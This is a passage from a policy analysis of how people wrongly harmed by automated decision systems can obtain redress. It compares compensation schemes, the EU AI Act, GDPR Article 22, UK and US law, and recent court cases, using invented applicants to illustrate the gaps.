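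The case for fixed sums is that people get paid sooner and don't have to document losses from 25 years ago. They don't necessarily save public money. Topping up earlier shortfall claimants to £75,000 cost about £120 million, more than the £90.6 million spent on legal fees to run the shortfall scheme.

The Dutch operation had cost €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, of which only about €1.7 billion was basic compensation. The rest covers debts, further losses and practical support as well as administration. But the programme's agency still employed the equivalent of 2,320 full-time staff in early 2025, and NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that the budget is approaching €12 billion. This shouldn't be taken as the normal price of correcting an error. Much of the money pays for harm that built up over years as small debts grew into evictions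 or bankruptcies, which an earlier look-back review could have prevented.

Any scheme quick enough to be useful will overpay some people. About 60% of recognised Dutch parents received exactly the €30,000 minimum, which suggests that officials had calculated a smaller amount for many of them. Some Robodebt refunds went to people who really had been overpaid benefits. The business department accepts that fixed sums increase the risk of error and fraud, and relies on identity checks to limit the fraud. The National Audit Office, whose job is to protect public money, concluded that administrators must accept some risk of overpaying. Requiring stricter proof would reduce overpayments but also exclude people who no longer have their papers. The Ministry of Defence found a sensible compromise for veterans harmed by its former ban on gay personnel, accepting a plausible account unless its own records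 contradict it.

The organisation whose software caused the harm should pay more of the cost, because expecting to pay would give it a stronger reason to look for faults early. Taxpayers have funded the Horizon schemes, and in June 2026 a parliamentary committee urged Fujitsu to make an interim payment "immediately", as Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reports.

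### Harm that money doesn't reach

A family with unpaid debts may have to hand its compensation to creditors, and a lump sum can disqualify someone from benefits. The Dutch government therefore wrote off €1.06 billion in debts to public bodies and paid private creditors an average of €13,921 for each of 15,502 parents. British officials arranged for Horizon payments not to count against means-tested benefits.

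Some of the people harmed never received a decision themselves. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague published a ruling that the Dutch state is liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, according to the parliamentary questions *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026). A look-back review that lists only the people named on the decisions will miss children like these.

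Dutch municipalities also offer affected families practical help, for example with housing, debt or mental health. In March 2026, three municipalities with many affected families had waiting lists. *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026) reports that a bill the government sent to parliament in October would set out the steps and time limits more clearly and give parents living abroad the same terms. Members of parliament had asked Palmen how many people had received enough help to get on with their lives, and she said she couldn't give a number.

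## Does the EU AI Act give people a workable way to get redress?

The EU AI Act does not require an organisation to search its past decisions for other people harmed by a fault, or to pay them. The Act mostly regulates AI systems as products, setting conditions for their sale and use and giving public authorities the power to enforce them. It also gives affected people a few rights.

Clara, an invented applicant, applies for an office job in March 2028. The employer has bought a system that scores CVs out of 100, and it rejects everyone below 70. Clara gets 61 because the software overlooked her most recent job, which would have raised her score to 78. She knows only that the employer has turned her down. The system first went on sale in January 2028, so the Act's rules for hiring software apply to it in full. Applicants screened by older systems may have much weaker rights.

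| | What Clara can demand | Who has to act | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice (Article 26(11)) | To know that the employer uses a high-risk system | Employer | She can complain, and the authority can fine the employer |
| Explanation (Article 86) | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Employer | She can complain or try a national court |
| Complaint (Article 85) | That the authority take her complaint into account | Market surveillance authority | The Act gives her no appeal |
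| Documents (Article 77) | Nothing herself, but an equality body can ask | Market surveillance authority | Only the equality body can pursue it |
| Correction of the system (Article 79) | Nothing | Provider or employer, on the authority's order | Only the authority can enforce the order |
| Collective action (Article 110) | Nothing herself, but an approved organisation may sue | Employer or provider | A court decides |
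| Reversal, human review or compensation | Nothing | Nobody | She has to rely on other laws |

### Notice and explanation

Under Article 26(11), the employer must tell Clara that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make a decision about her. The article doesn't specify when or how, so a line in the job advert may be enough. According to the Act's recitals, the non-binding notes that explain its purpose, the employer should also describe what the system is for and mention her right to an explanation. The employer doesn't have to tell her that she was rejected because of a low score.

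An employer that gives no notice risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a company with a turnover of €20 million would pay at most €600,000. These penalties are serious, but somebody first has to discover that the employer gave no notice, and Clara is badly placed to do that.

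If she does learn about the system, she can ask for an explanation. The current wording of Article 86, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". This right is broad in some ways. The decision must affect her significantly, as losing a job opportunity presumably does, but she only has to consider that it harmed her rights, not prove it. The article also covers any decision based on the system's output, so the employer can't avoid it by having a recruiter approve each rejection.

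The explanation may still not help Clara. The employer could reply that the system scored her CV on experience and qualifications, that her score was below the cut-off, and that a recruiter confirmed the result. That would arguably satisfy Article 86 without telling her that the software had missed a job. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed a version that would also have covered "the related input data". Those words would have been the most useful part of the article for an error like Clara's, but they were dropped in negotiations with national governments.

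Article 86 sets no deadline for a reply. It also puts the duty to explain only on the deployer, here the employer, which may not know why the system produced a score of 61. The provider has to give the employer instructions for interpreting the output, but it doesn't have to give Clara an explanation.

Many people can't use the right because it covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Hiring, credit, public benefits and education are on the list, but renting a home isn't, so Mary Louis would have had to argue that SafeRent's tenant score was a credit score. A provider can also decide that a listed system isn't high-risk because it performs only a minor task, such as sorting files. The provider must document its reasoning, and authorities can ask to see it, but applicants can't. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so it doesn't affect Clara's case.

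The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the Act probably would not have covered Robodebt, MiDAS or Horizon.

Finally, Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An employer could tell Clara that data protection law covers her request, and she would have to start again under that law. In *The Constitutional Right to an Effective Remedy in the Digital Age*, De Gregorio and Demková (2024) see this as a general problem with EU digital law. Lawmakers have kept adding procedures, and the overlaps make it harder to know which one to use and how it works.

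### If the employer refuses to explain

An employer that hides its use of the system risks a €15 million fine under the Act. The Act's list of fines leaves out Article 86, the right to an explanation, so an employer that admits to using the system but refuses to explain the decision faces no fine set at EU level. Article 99 requires each country to set penalties for any breach of the Act, so a national law could fill the gap, but Clara's protection would then depend on where she lives.

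The European Union's 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), makes an exception for some large technology companies. The European Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into the largest online platforms. It can fine these companies for breaching any applicable article, including Article 86. It can also act on an individual's complaint and order a company to keep its data, and it must publish its decisions with the company's name. But it supervises an employer only if the employer, or another company in the same group, is also the provider. So a technology company that screened applicants with its own model could face an EU-level fine for refusing to explain a decision, but Clara's employer could not, because it bought its system.

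Clara could also go to court. De Gregorio and Demková explain that EU law requires a remedy for every right it creates, and that national procedures must not make a right "virtually impossible or excessively difficult" to use. A national court might therefore order the employer to explain, but Clara would have to pay a lawyer, and the explanation may tell her only that experience counted. The EU's highest court has also let countries require people to go to an authority before they sue. Such a rule would work badly here, because the authority doesn't have to reach a decision on her complaint.

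### What a complaint can achieve

Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to think somebody has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. This includes trade unions and campaign groups, even if the decision didn't affect them. But a wrong rejection isn't in itself a breach, because the Act requires a suitable level of accuracy overall, and a system can reach that level while misjudging a particular job applicant. The applicant would have to complain about something else, such as a missing notice, or argue that the software reads CVs too badly to meet the accuracy requirement. Applicants can hardly make the second argument without knowing that the software misread their own CVs.

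Authorities must ensure that complaints are "taken into account" in their market surveillance and handle them under their own procedures. The Act sets no deadline and doesn't require the authority to tell the person who complained what it decided. The Parliament's 2023 version would have required authorities to inform people of the outcome and given people the right to go to court if an authority did nothing. The final text includes neither provision, although a country's own administrative law may provide something similar.

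The amendment gives national authorities and companies under investigation rights that individual complainants lack. When a national authority sends the AI Office a reasoned request, the office must say within four months whether it will act. A company under investigation can see much of the office's file.

A complaint under Article 85 therefore works more like a tip to the police than an appeal. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, complaints from individuals will be essential to effective enforcement, and authorities can inspect a provider's documentation, data sets and source code. An investigator with those powers could find the fault in the CV reader much more easily than Clara could. But the authority decides whether to investigate, and one rejected applicant's complaint is unlikely to be its first priority.

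### Help from an equality body

Clara may do better with one of the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body or, in some countries, an ombudsman. Article 77 gives these bodies access to the information and documents that the Act requires companies to keep, when they need them for their work. If the documents aren't enough to show whether somebody violated a right, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system. Someone investigating the Dutch childcare model could have requested such a test to check how the model treated foreign nationality.

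The equality body doesn't have to take Clara's case, and Article 77 doesn't entitle her to see what it finds. Her problem may also fall outside the body's mandate. The software missed her last job, which is discrimination only if it makes that mistake more often with, say, foreign employers or women returning from leave.

The amendment also requires a rights body to request documents from the market surveillance authority, which must provide access without undue delay and ask the company for them if necessary. Originally, the body could ask the company directly and had only to inform the authority. Rights bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to approach companies directly, but those without such powers now depend on an authority that some countries had not yet named.

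### Fixing the system without fixing the decision

If the authority does investigate and finds that the software often skips jobs, it can order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most, under Article 79. The Act handles this part of redress best. The correction also extends beyond one employer, because the provider has to fix every copy it has supplied in the EU.

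By then somebody else has the job Clara applied for. The order concerns the system, and the Act doesn't require the employer to rescore people it has already rejected. The employer must assign trained staff to oversee the system and give them the power to override its scores, but Clara has no right to have one of them look at her CV.

Article 99 still gives the employer a modest incentive to help her. Authorities deciding on a fine should consider how many people the breach affected, how much damage they suffered, and what the company did to reduce the harm. An employer that invited wrongly rejected applicants to its next round of interviews might therefore pay a smaller fine, though the money goes to public funds.

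Article 110 helps people sue together for compensation they are owed, but it doesn't create a right to compensation. It adds the AI Act to the laws covered by the EU's directive on representative actions, which lets approved organisations, mostly consumer groups, sue a business on behalf of many people. Courts can order redress, including compensation, but only of the kinds that other EU or national laws already make available. The directive protects consumers, which plainly includes Nadia, who wanted a loan for herself, but arguably not a person looking for work.

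### When these rights apply

The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, because the technical standards weren't ready and many countries hadn't set up their authorities.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| 27 July 2026 | Article 110 on collective action |
| 2 August 2026 | Everything without a date of its own, apparently including Articles 77, 85 and 86 |
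| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, including notice under Article 26(11) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Articles 85 and 86 are outside the chapter that lawmakers postponed. The list of application dates in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives them no separate date, so on its plain wording they have applied since 2 August 2026. Two law firms' summaries support this reading in general terms. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as limited to the high-risk chapter, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* states that duties the amendment doesn't address keep their original dates.

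It is much less clear whether a job applicant rejected today can use Article 86. The argument that she can is that the article refers to high-risk systems "listed in Annex III", which includes hiring software, and that an employer can explain a decision without waiting for technical standards. The opposing argument is that no system is legally high-risk until Article 6, which classifies systems, applies in December 2027. The second argument seems stronger, though this is an interpretation and not settled law. It also fits the expectation that reporting of serious incidents will begin only in December 2027.

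The exemption for older systems may also limit the right to an explanation under Article 86. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the high-risk rules start only if its design changes significantly after that date. Every system in use today will have been on the market before then. Read literally, the exemption covers the whole Act apart from the bans, including Article 86. A court could read it more narrowly. According to the amendment's recitals, the exemption is meant to spare companies new requirements and certification, and a company can explain a decision without either.

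The exemption could last for years. If a hiring product goes on sale in November 2027, its provider can keep selling identical copies after the deadline. An employer could install one in 2031 and owe applicants no notice and perhaps no explanation. Public authorities must make their older systems comply by August 2030, but private employers have no such deadline. Lawmakers postponed the rules for 16 months, which also extended the exemption to every product launched in that time. Providers now have a reason to launch early and then avoid significant changes, even ones that would make the system more accurate. It is debatable whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change.

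An applicant can still complain about the parts of the Act that already apply. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer her emotions in a video interview, except for medical or safety reasons. Since August 2026, the provider of an interview chatbot must also design it to make clear to applicants that they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious.

### Who would receive the complaint

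Countries had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, found that by 17 June 2026 only nine of the 27 had designated both a market surveillance authority and the separate authority that oversees product certifiers. Another 12 had made partial progress, including Germany and France, which still had only draft laws to name their market surveillance authorities. Six had named neither. All 27 had named their fundamental rights bodies, from one each in Hungary and Latvia to 20 in Germany. But until a country names its market surveillance authority, an equality body using Article 77 has nobody to ask.

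The Commission's own list of national contact points was even shorter, with eight entries, three of them awaiting final national approval. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the same eight in the summer of 2026. Some countries were missing even though they had already passed the necessary laws. The Commission can take legal action against a country that missed the deadline.

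A contact point may not help Clara anyway. The Commission describes it as a contact for the public as well as for other authorities, but *Single Point of Contact*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes one that serves the AI Office and other countries' authorities. Euronews (2025) reports that Ireland has spread the work across some 15 authorities. Authorities that specialise in an industry should understand its systems better, but an applicant first has to find the right authority.

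Denmark shows that naming an authority may not be enough. The institute counts it among the nine because of a law in force since August 2025. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that when the Act's transparency rules took effect a year later, the Danish ministry said it was still working out who would supervise them. The earlier law probably covers only part of the Act, and a second bill lapsed when Denmark held an election in March. Johan Busse, who chairs the country's data ethics council, said that someone who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. Danish industry also objected, because companies had to follow rules that no authority was ready to explain.

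Authorities also need staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises *New York Times* reporting that staff and budget limits have hampered enforcement and that the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. The amendment requires adequate resources for the office but leaves the amount to the normal EU budget process. The national authorities that would handle most hiring complaints have to compete for funding within their own countries.

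It is too early to judge the complaints route by its results, since most of the duties a rejected applicant would rely on don't apply yet. It may still be hard to judge later. Countries must report their fines and any related court cases to the Commission each year, but they don't have to report how many complaints they received or what became of them. Without those figures, nobody will be able to calculate even the basic rates that US health insurers have to publish.

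### A product law with rights added late

These rights are weak in large part because of the Act's origins. The Commission's 2021 proposal gave affected people no right to complain or to receive an explanation. The Parliament added both in 2023, but negotiators then removed the parts that would have forced an authority to answer. The Act's stated purpose begins with improving the EU's internal market (Article 1, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Market surveillance is a system for getting unsafe goods off the shelves. It suits a dangerous toaster, because a recall removes the danger, but withdrawing a hiring system doesn't reverse the rejections it has already made.

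Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act already overregulates high-risk systems and that the amendment mostly provided more time. This is compatible with the criticism that the Act gives affected people too little. A provider may have to spend heavily on documentation and testing before it sells a system, while an applicant the system misjudges has no right to a reply when they complain to the authorities. Requiring authorities to answer complaints would add almost nothing to the provider's costs.

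The best defence of the Act is that the records it requires will help people win claims under other laws. Its recitals state that EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people harmed by AI, and on this view the Act supplies the evidence. Providers must record how they designed and tested a high-risk system and keep that documentation for ten years. The system must also log its operation automatically. Clara's lawyer would therefore know which records to ask a court for, as the Horizon subpostmasters did not, and an employer or provider that couldn't produce them would have to explain why.

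This argument is strong for claims about the system as a whole, such as a claim that it disadvantages older applicants, because the provider's test results may show the pattern. It is weaker for an error in one person's file. The Act details what logs must contain only for certain biometric identification systems. A hiring system might record that it gave Clara a 61 without keeping the work history it extracted from her CV, the one record that would prove the mistake. Technical standards could settle what providers should log, but according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by the time of the update, and it covers how providers manage quality.

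Employers can also delete logs too soon, since the Act generally requires them to keep logs for only six months. If the software had skipped people's jobs for eight months before anyone noticed, an employer that kept logs for only the required six months would have lost the records of about a quarter of the affected applicants. The AI Office can order a company to preserve its data, but it doesn't supervise ordinary employers like Clara's.

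## What do other laws add?

Clara has stronger rights under an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It has applied across the EU since May 2018 and covers nearly every organisation that handles information about people. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of the data the employer holds about her, including her score, normally free and within a month. If her latest job is missing from the copy, she has found the error. Article 16 then lets her have the record corrected, but the correction doesn't oblige the employer to reconsider her application.

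A person's right to contest a decision comes from Article 22, which restricts decisions that software makes alone. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), it applies when software makes a decision without meaningful human involvement and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, such as the refusal of a benefit or loan. An organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human step in. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

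Article 82 of the GDPR adds compensation for financial loss or distress. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a person claiming compensation must prove that a breach of the GDPR harmed her, but that the harm needn't be serious. Suppose Nadia's bank refused her because of the paid-off car loan in her file, and she then borrowed €10,000 elsewhere for three years at 9% interest instead of 6%. The mistake cost her about €500, and the bank is liable unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. Her claim looks sound, but a lawyer would probably charge more than €500 to bring it.

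She could complain to a data protection authority for free. If the authority didn't deal with her complaint, or didn't update her for three months, she could take the authority to court, a right the AI Act doesn't give her.

### How much human involvement is enough?

Under 2017 guidelines from EU data protection authorities, an employer can't avoid Article 22 by having someone approve every score after "a token review". Dutch judges have since had to decide what counts as one. Drivers from the UK and Portugal sued Uber in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters, after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in most of these decisions had been little more than symbolic, and ordered Uber to explain them. Six months later a lower court ordered Uber to pay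 €584,000 in penalties because it still hadn't properly complied. In a related case, the Court of Appeal treated fraud scores at Ola, another ride-hailing company, as automated decisions.

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber a further €824,990,000 in August 2026. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, software suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings between 2018 and 2022, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. Uber has appealed. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber says its policies include human reviews.

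This case shows the value of complaining as a group. It began in 2020, when a human rights association complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to the French regulator (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). Few of them, acting alone, could have made a company of Uber's size change its practice. But the decision took six years, and the Dutch authority hasn't published the number of drivers affected (Rijo, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026). The fine goes to the Dutch state, so a driver who lost income in 2019 still has to bring his own claim.

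The Court of Justice has ruled on companies that produce a score and leave the decision to someone else. A German woman who had been refused a loan asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and SCHUFA withheld the details. In December 2023 the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had it ruled the other way, neither company would have owed her a full explanation, since SCHUFA hadn't refused the loan and the bank didn't know the method. In the US, SafeRent and Workday relied on the same division between scoring and deciding.

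In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court ruled in February 2025 that such an explanation must describe the procedure and principles the company actually applied to the person's data, in terms she can follow. Handing over a formula therefore isn't enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much she may see. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to comply.

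Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already entitles people to evidence for a reversal. Their argument is most convincing for wrong data, because Article 15 covers the file. Nadia's rent record falls under the right to give her side. It is much harder to read the rulings as requiring a bank to train 100 alternative models and tell her how many would have approved her.

The right to contest also does not apply when a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. If a recruiter seriously considers Clara's score of 61 and then rejects her, she loses her right under Article 22, even if he relied on a misleading score. Human checks before a decision often miss the model's errors, so the recruiter's review is a doubtful substitute for the right to contest.

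### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The amended article would instead say when such decisions are allowed. A company could also rely on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

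National governments have resisted part of the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise between them dropped the new structure. A Council of the EU draft from May 2026 keeps the present right, but its recitals would still let a company automate a decision that a human could have made. The draft also keeps the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision. Nadia would therefore lose one argument that the bank shouldn't have automated her refusal, but she could still have a person review it.

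A proposed change to access requests may matter more. Under the Commission's version, an organisation could refuse a request from someone who "abuses" the right for purposes other than protecting her data. An employer might say this of Clara, who wants her file to dispute a rejection. The May draft requires evidence of an abusive intention, such as provoking a refusal to demand compensation. But it also gives the example of a request intended "to adversely affect a judicial procedure", and a company facing a lawsuit could try to interpret that phrase broadly. Uber's drivers used access requests to defend their rights at work. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) cites a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights.

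The Commission rejects this description. Its commissioner for justice, Michael McGrath, says simplification "does not mean deregulation" (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*). Some businesses think governments have conceded too much. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, calls the retreat a step in entirely the wrong direction.

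EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and Parliament expects to settle its position in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Parliament has more than 1,000 amendments to consider (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Until the two sides agree, Article 22 stays as it is.

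### EU rules on liability, credit and platform work

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to sue over AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company was at fault, a court could also have presumed, in some cases, that the fault caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have helped Clara prove a claim, but she would still have needed a national law that made the employer or provider liable.

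The new Product Liability Directive covers products marketed after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. But the directive compensates only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It would help a patient whose diagnostic software missed a tumour, but it doesn't cover Clara's lost job or Nadia's extra interest, which are financial losses. Among people whose cases were wrongly decided, someone who developed a recognised psychological illness after a false fraud accusation comes closest to qualifying, but she would have to show that the software itself was unsafe.

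Two sector laws do more. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, requires a lender to tell a refused applicant if it assessed her automatically. She can then ask for an explanation, give her own view and have the lender review the decision. These rights apply when the assessment "involves" automated processing, so the lender can't avoid them by adding a human to the process, as it might avoid Article 22. The directive covers most consumer loans but not mortgages, so it would help Nadia but not Aisha.

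The Platform Work Directive goes further still for people who work through apps. Only a human may close an account. A platform that suspends an account or refuses to pay must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can discuss the decision with a contact person and ask for a review, to which the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, including changing the software or no longer using it. The directive covers every stage of redress except the search for others affected. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, so nobody yet knows how platforms will behave.

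### Discrimination and human rights law

Some laws apply to AI decisions without mentioning software. Chatham House describes a 2018 Finnish case in which a lender refused someone credit based on statistics about other people, including their gender, first language, age and area of residence. A tribunal found the refusal discriminatory and prohibited the lender from using the method. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that predicted which claimants were likely to commit fraud. The government wouldn't disclose how SyRI worked, and the court held that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life.

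Rulings like these can end a bad system for everyone, which individual appeals failed to do in the Dutch childcare affair. They are less useful to a person whose file contains a mistake unrelated to her sex or origin. Italian courts partly address this problem for public decisions by letting people who challenge a decision demand the algorithm and its source code.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about the decision, lets them respond, and gives them a way to obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

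People can therefore no longer argue that software should never have made the decision, but they have kept most of the rights that help after an error. These rights now cover nearly every significant decision made without meaningful human involvement, whatever legal ground the organisation relies on. The act also requires organisations to acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days, but it sets no deadline for the human review.

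Group claims are difficult to bring. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court blocked a claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users because the law required proof of what each person had suffered. A lawyer for the 1,500 people in Nadia's look-back review would probably have to sign them up one by one.

### The United States

US federal law makes lenders give reasons and correct files, but it seldom entitles anyone to a second decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender has 30 days to tell an applicant that it has refused her, and must give the main reasons or tell her how to get them. The same rules apply whether a person or a model made the decision. The official commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and the lender needn't explain how each one counted against her. Still, a reason as brief as "excessive obligations" would prompt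 Nadia to check her debts.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers reports that one company compiles about a person for another to use, such as credit files and background checks on tenants. Anyone refused because of such a report can get a free copy and dispute it. The company that compiled it generally has 30 days to investigate, and must delete anything it can't verify. An employer has to send the applicant the report before rejecting her because of it, which gives her an unusual chance to catch an error before the decision is made. A landlord or lender doesn't have to reconsider a refusal after the report is corrected.

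People can sue under both acts, alone or in groups, but they must show that the error affected them. In 2011, a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because the credit agency TransUnion had flagged him as a possible match for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert. In 2021, the Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them claim damages for the alerts, because TransUnion hadn't sent the others' reports to anyone during the period in question.

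States have gone further on notice and review. From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as lending, housing and hiring, to tell people beforehand and to explain a decision on request. Businesses must also let people opt out, unless they offer an appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. Separate Californian rules require employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years, eight times as long as the AI Act's usual minimum for logs.

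Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI decisions in 2024, but postponed it and then replaced it in May 2026, before the main duties had taken effect. The new version drops many of the original's risk-management requirements and is due to apply from January 2027. After an unfavourable decision, a company will have to explain the software's role, let the person correct wrong data, and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. California's rules on automated technology also leave enforcement to public officials, so in both states an applicant with a good case may depend on whether officials choose to pursue it.

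### Lawsuits over hiring and health cover

Rejected job applicants rarely find out enough to sue. An exception is the case against iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software allegedly rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant applied twice with different birth dates and got an interview only as the younger candidate. The company settled with the US employment discrimination agency for $365,000 in 2023. In *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences*, Rana (2026) counts more than 200 qualified applicants, so the settlement averaged less than $1,900 each. The rule was simple enough for one person to test, but Rana points out that applicants usually can't tell which variables or which version of a system produced their rejection, because the company keeps those records.

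The case against Workday concerns much more complicated software. Derek Mobley, who had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform, alleges that its tools disadvantaged him because of his age, race and disability. In 2025 the judge let the age claim go ahead as a collective action, which people aged 40 and over can choose to join. Workday had told the court that employers used its tools to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. The judge ruled that the possible size of the group was not a reason to stop the claim, but she has not decided whether the tools discriminate.

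Another lawsuit, filed in January 2026 against the hiring software company Eightfold AI, is about whether the company's scores of job applicants count as reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If they do, applicants could see their scores and dispute the information behind them without proving discrimination. That would help someone in Clara's position more than a ruling about bias would, because her problem is a job missing from her record.

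The leading health insurance case, against UnitedHealth, concerns a tool that predicts how long older patients will need care after leaving hospital. The families who sued in 2023 allege that the company used the tool's predictions to cut off payment. They put the tool's error rate at 90%, but that figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law displaces them, but let the families argue that the company had broken its promise that clinicians would decide. Judges have also let parts of similar cases against Cigna and Humana proceed. None of these rulings establishes that an algorithm wrongly denied anyone care.

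In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases, the kind Louis brought against SafeRent. That leaves more of the enforcement to private plaintiffs, who need money and lawyers and whose cases usually take years.

### Canada, South Korea and an international treaty

Canada's federal government has had a directive on automated decisions since 2019. Departments must give notice, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them. A human must make the final decision when the impact is high. The directive covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including simple rule-based software, so a similar rule in Australia would have covered Robodebt. But the directive relies on appeals that exist elsewhere in Canadian law and doesn't let people sue a department for ignoring it.

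South Korea's AI law, in effect since January 2026, gives affected people a right to a clear explanation as far as is technically and reasonably possible. The country's data protection law gives a stronger right. Since 2024, it has allowed people to refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, or to ask for an explanation of it. If a refusal is valid, the organisation must generally either not apply the decision or have a person make it again.

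The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Article 14 requires countries to provide accessible and effective remedies when AI systems violate human rights. Affected people should get enough information to contest a decision and be able to complain to an authority. These requirements fit the evidence from past failures well, but they bind only countries that ratify the treaty. Those countries can choose how to carry out the requirements and how far to apply the treaty to private companies.

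### What the laws provide

The table simplifies each law, and most of the rights in it have exceptions.

| | Notice of automation | Reasons | Human review | Reversal | Money | Group claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk uses | Yes | No | No | No | Through other laws |
| GDPR | If no human is meaningfully involved | Same condition | Same condition | Only wrong data | For proven harm | Yes, through approved bodies |
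| Consumer Credit Directive | After a refusal | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed | National law | Yes, through approved bodies |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes | Yes, in writing | Within two weeks | If it infringed rights | If it can't be reversed | Representatives can act for workers |
| UK data law | If no human is meaningfully involved | Same condition | Same condition | Only wrong data | For proven harm | Difficult |
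| US credit laws | No | Yes | No | Only wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| California's rules | Before use | On request | One alternative to an opt-out | Not guaranteed | No | No |
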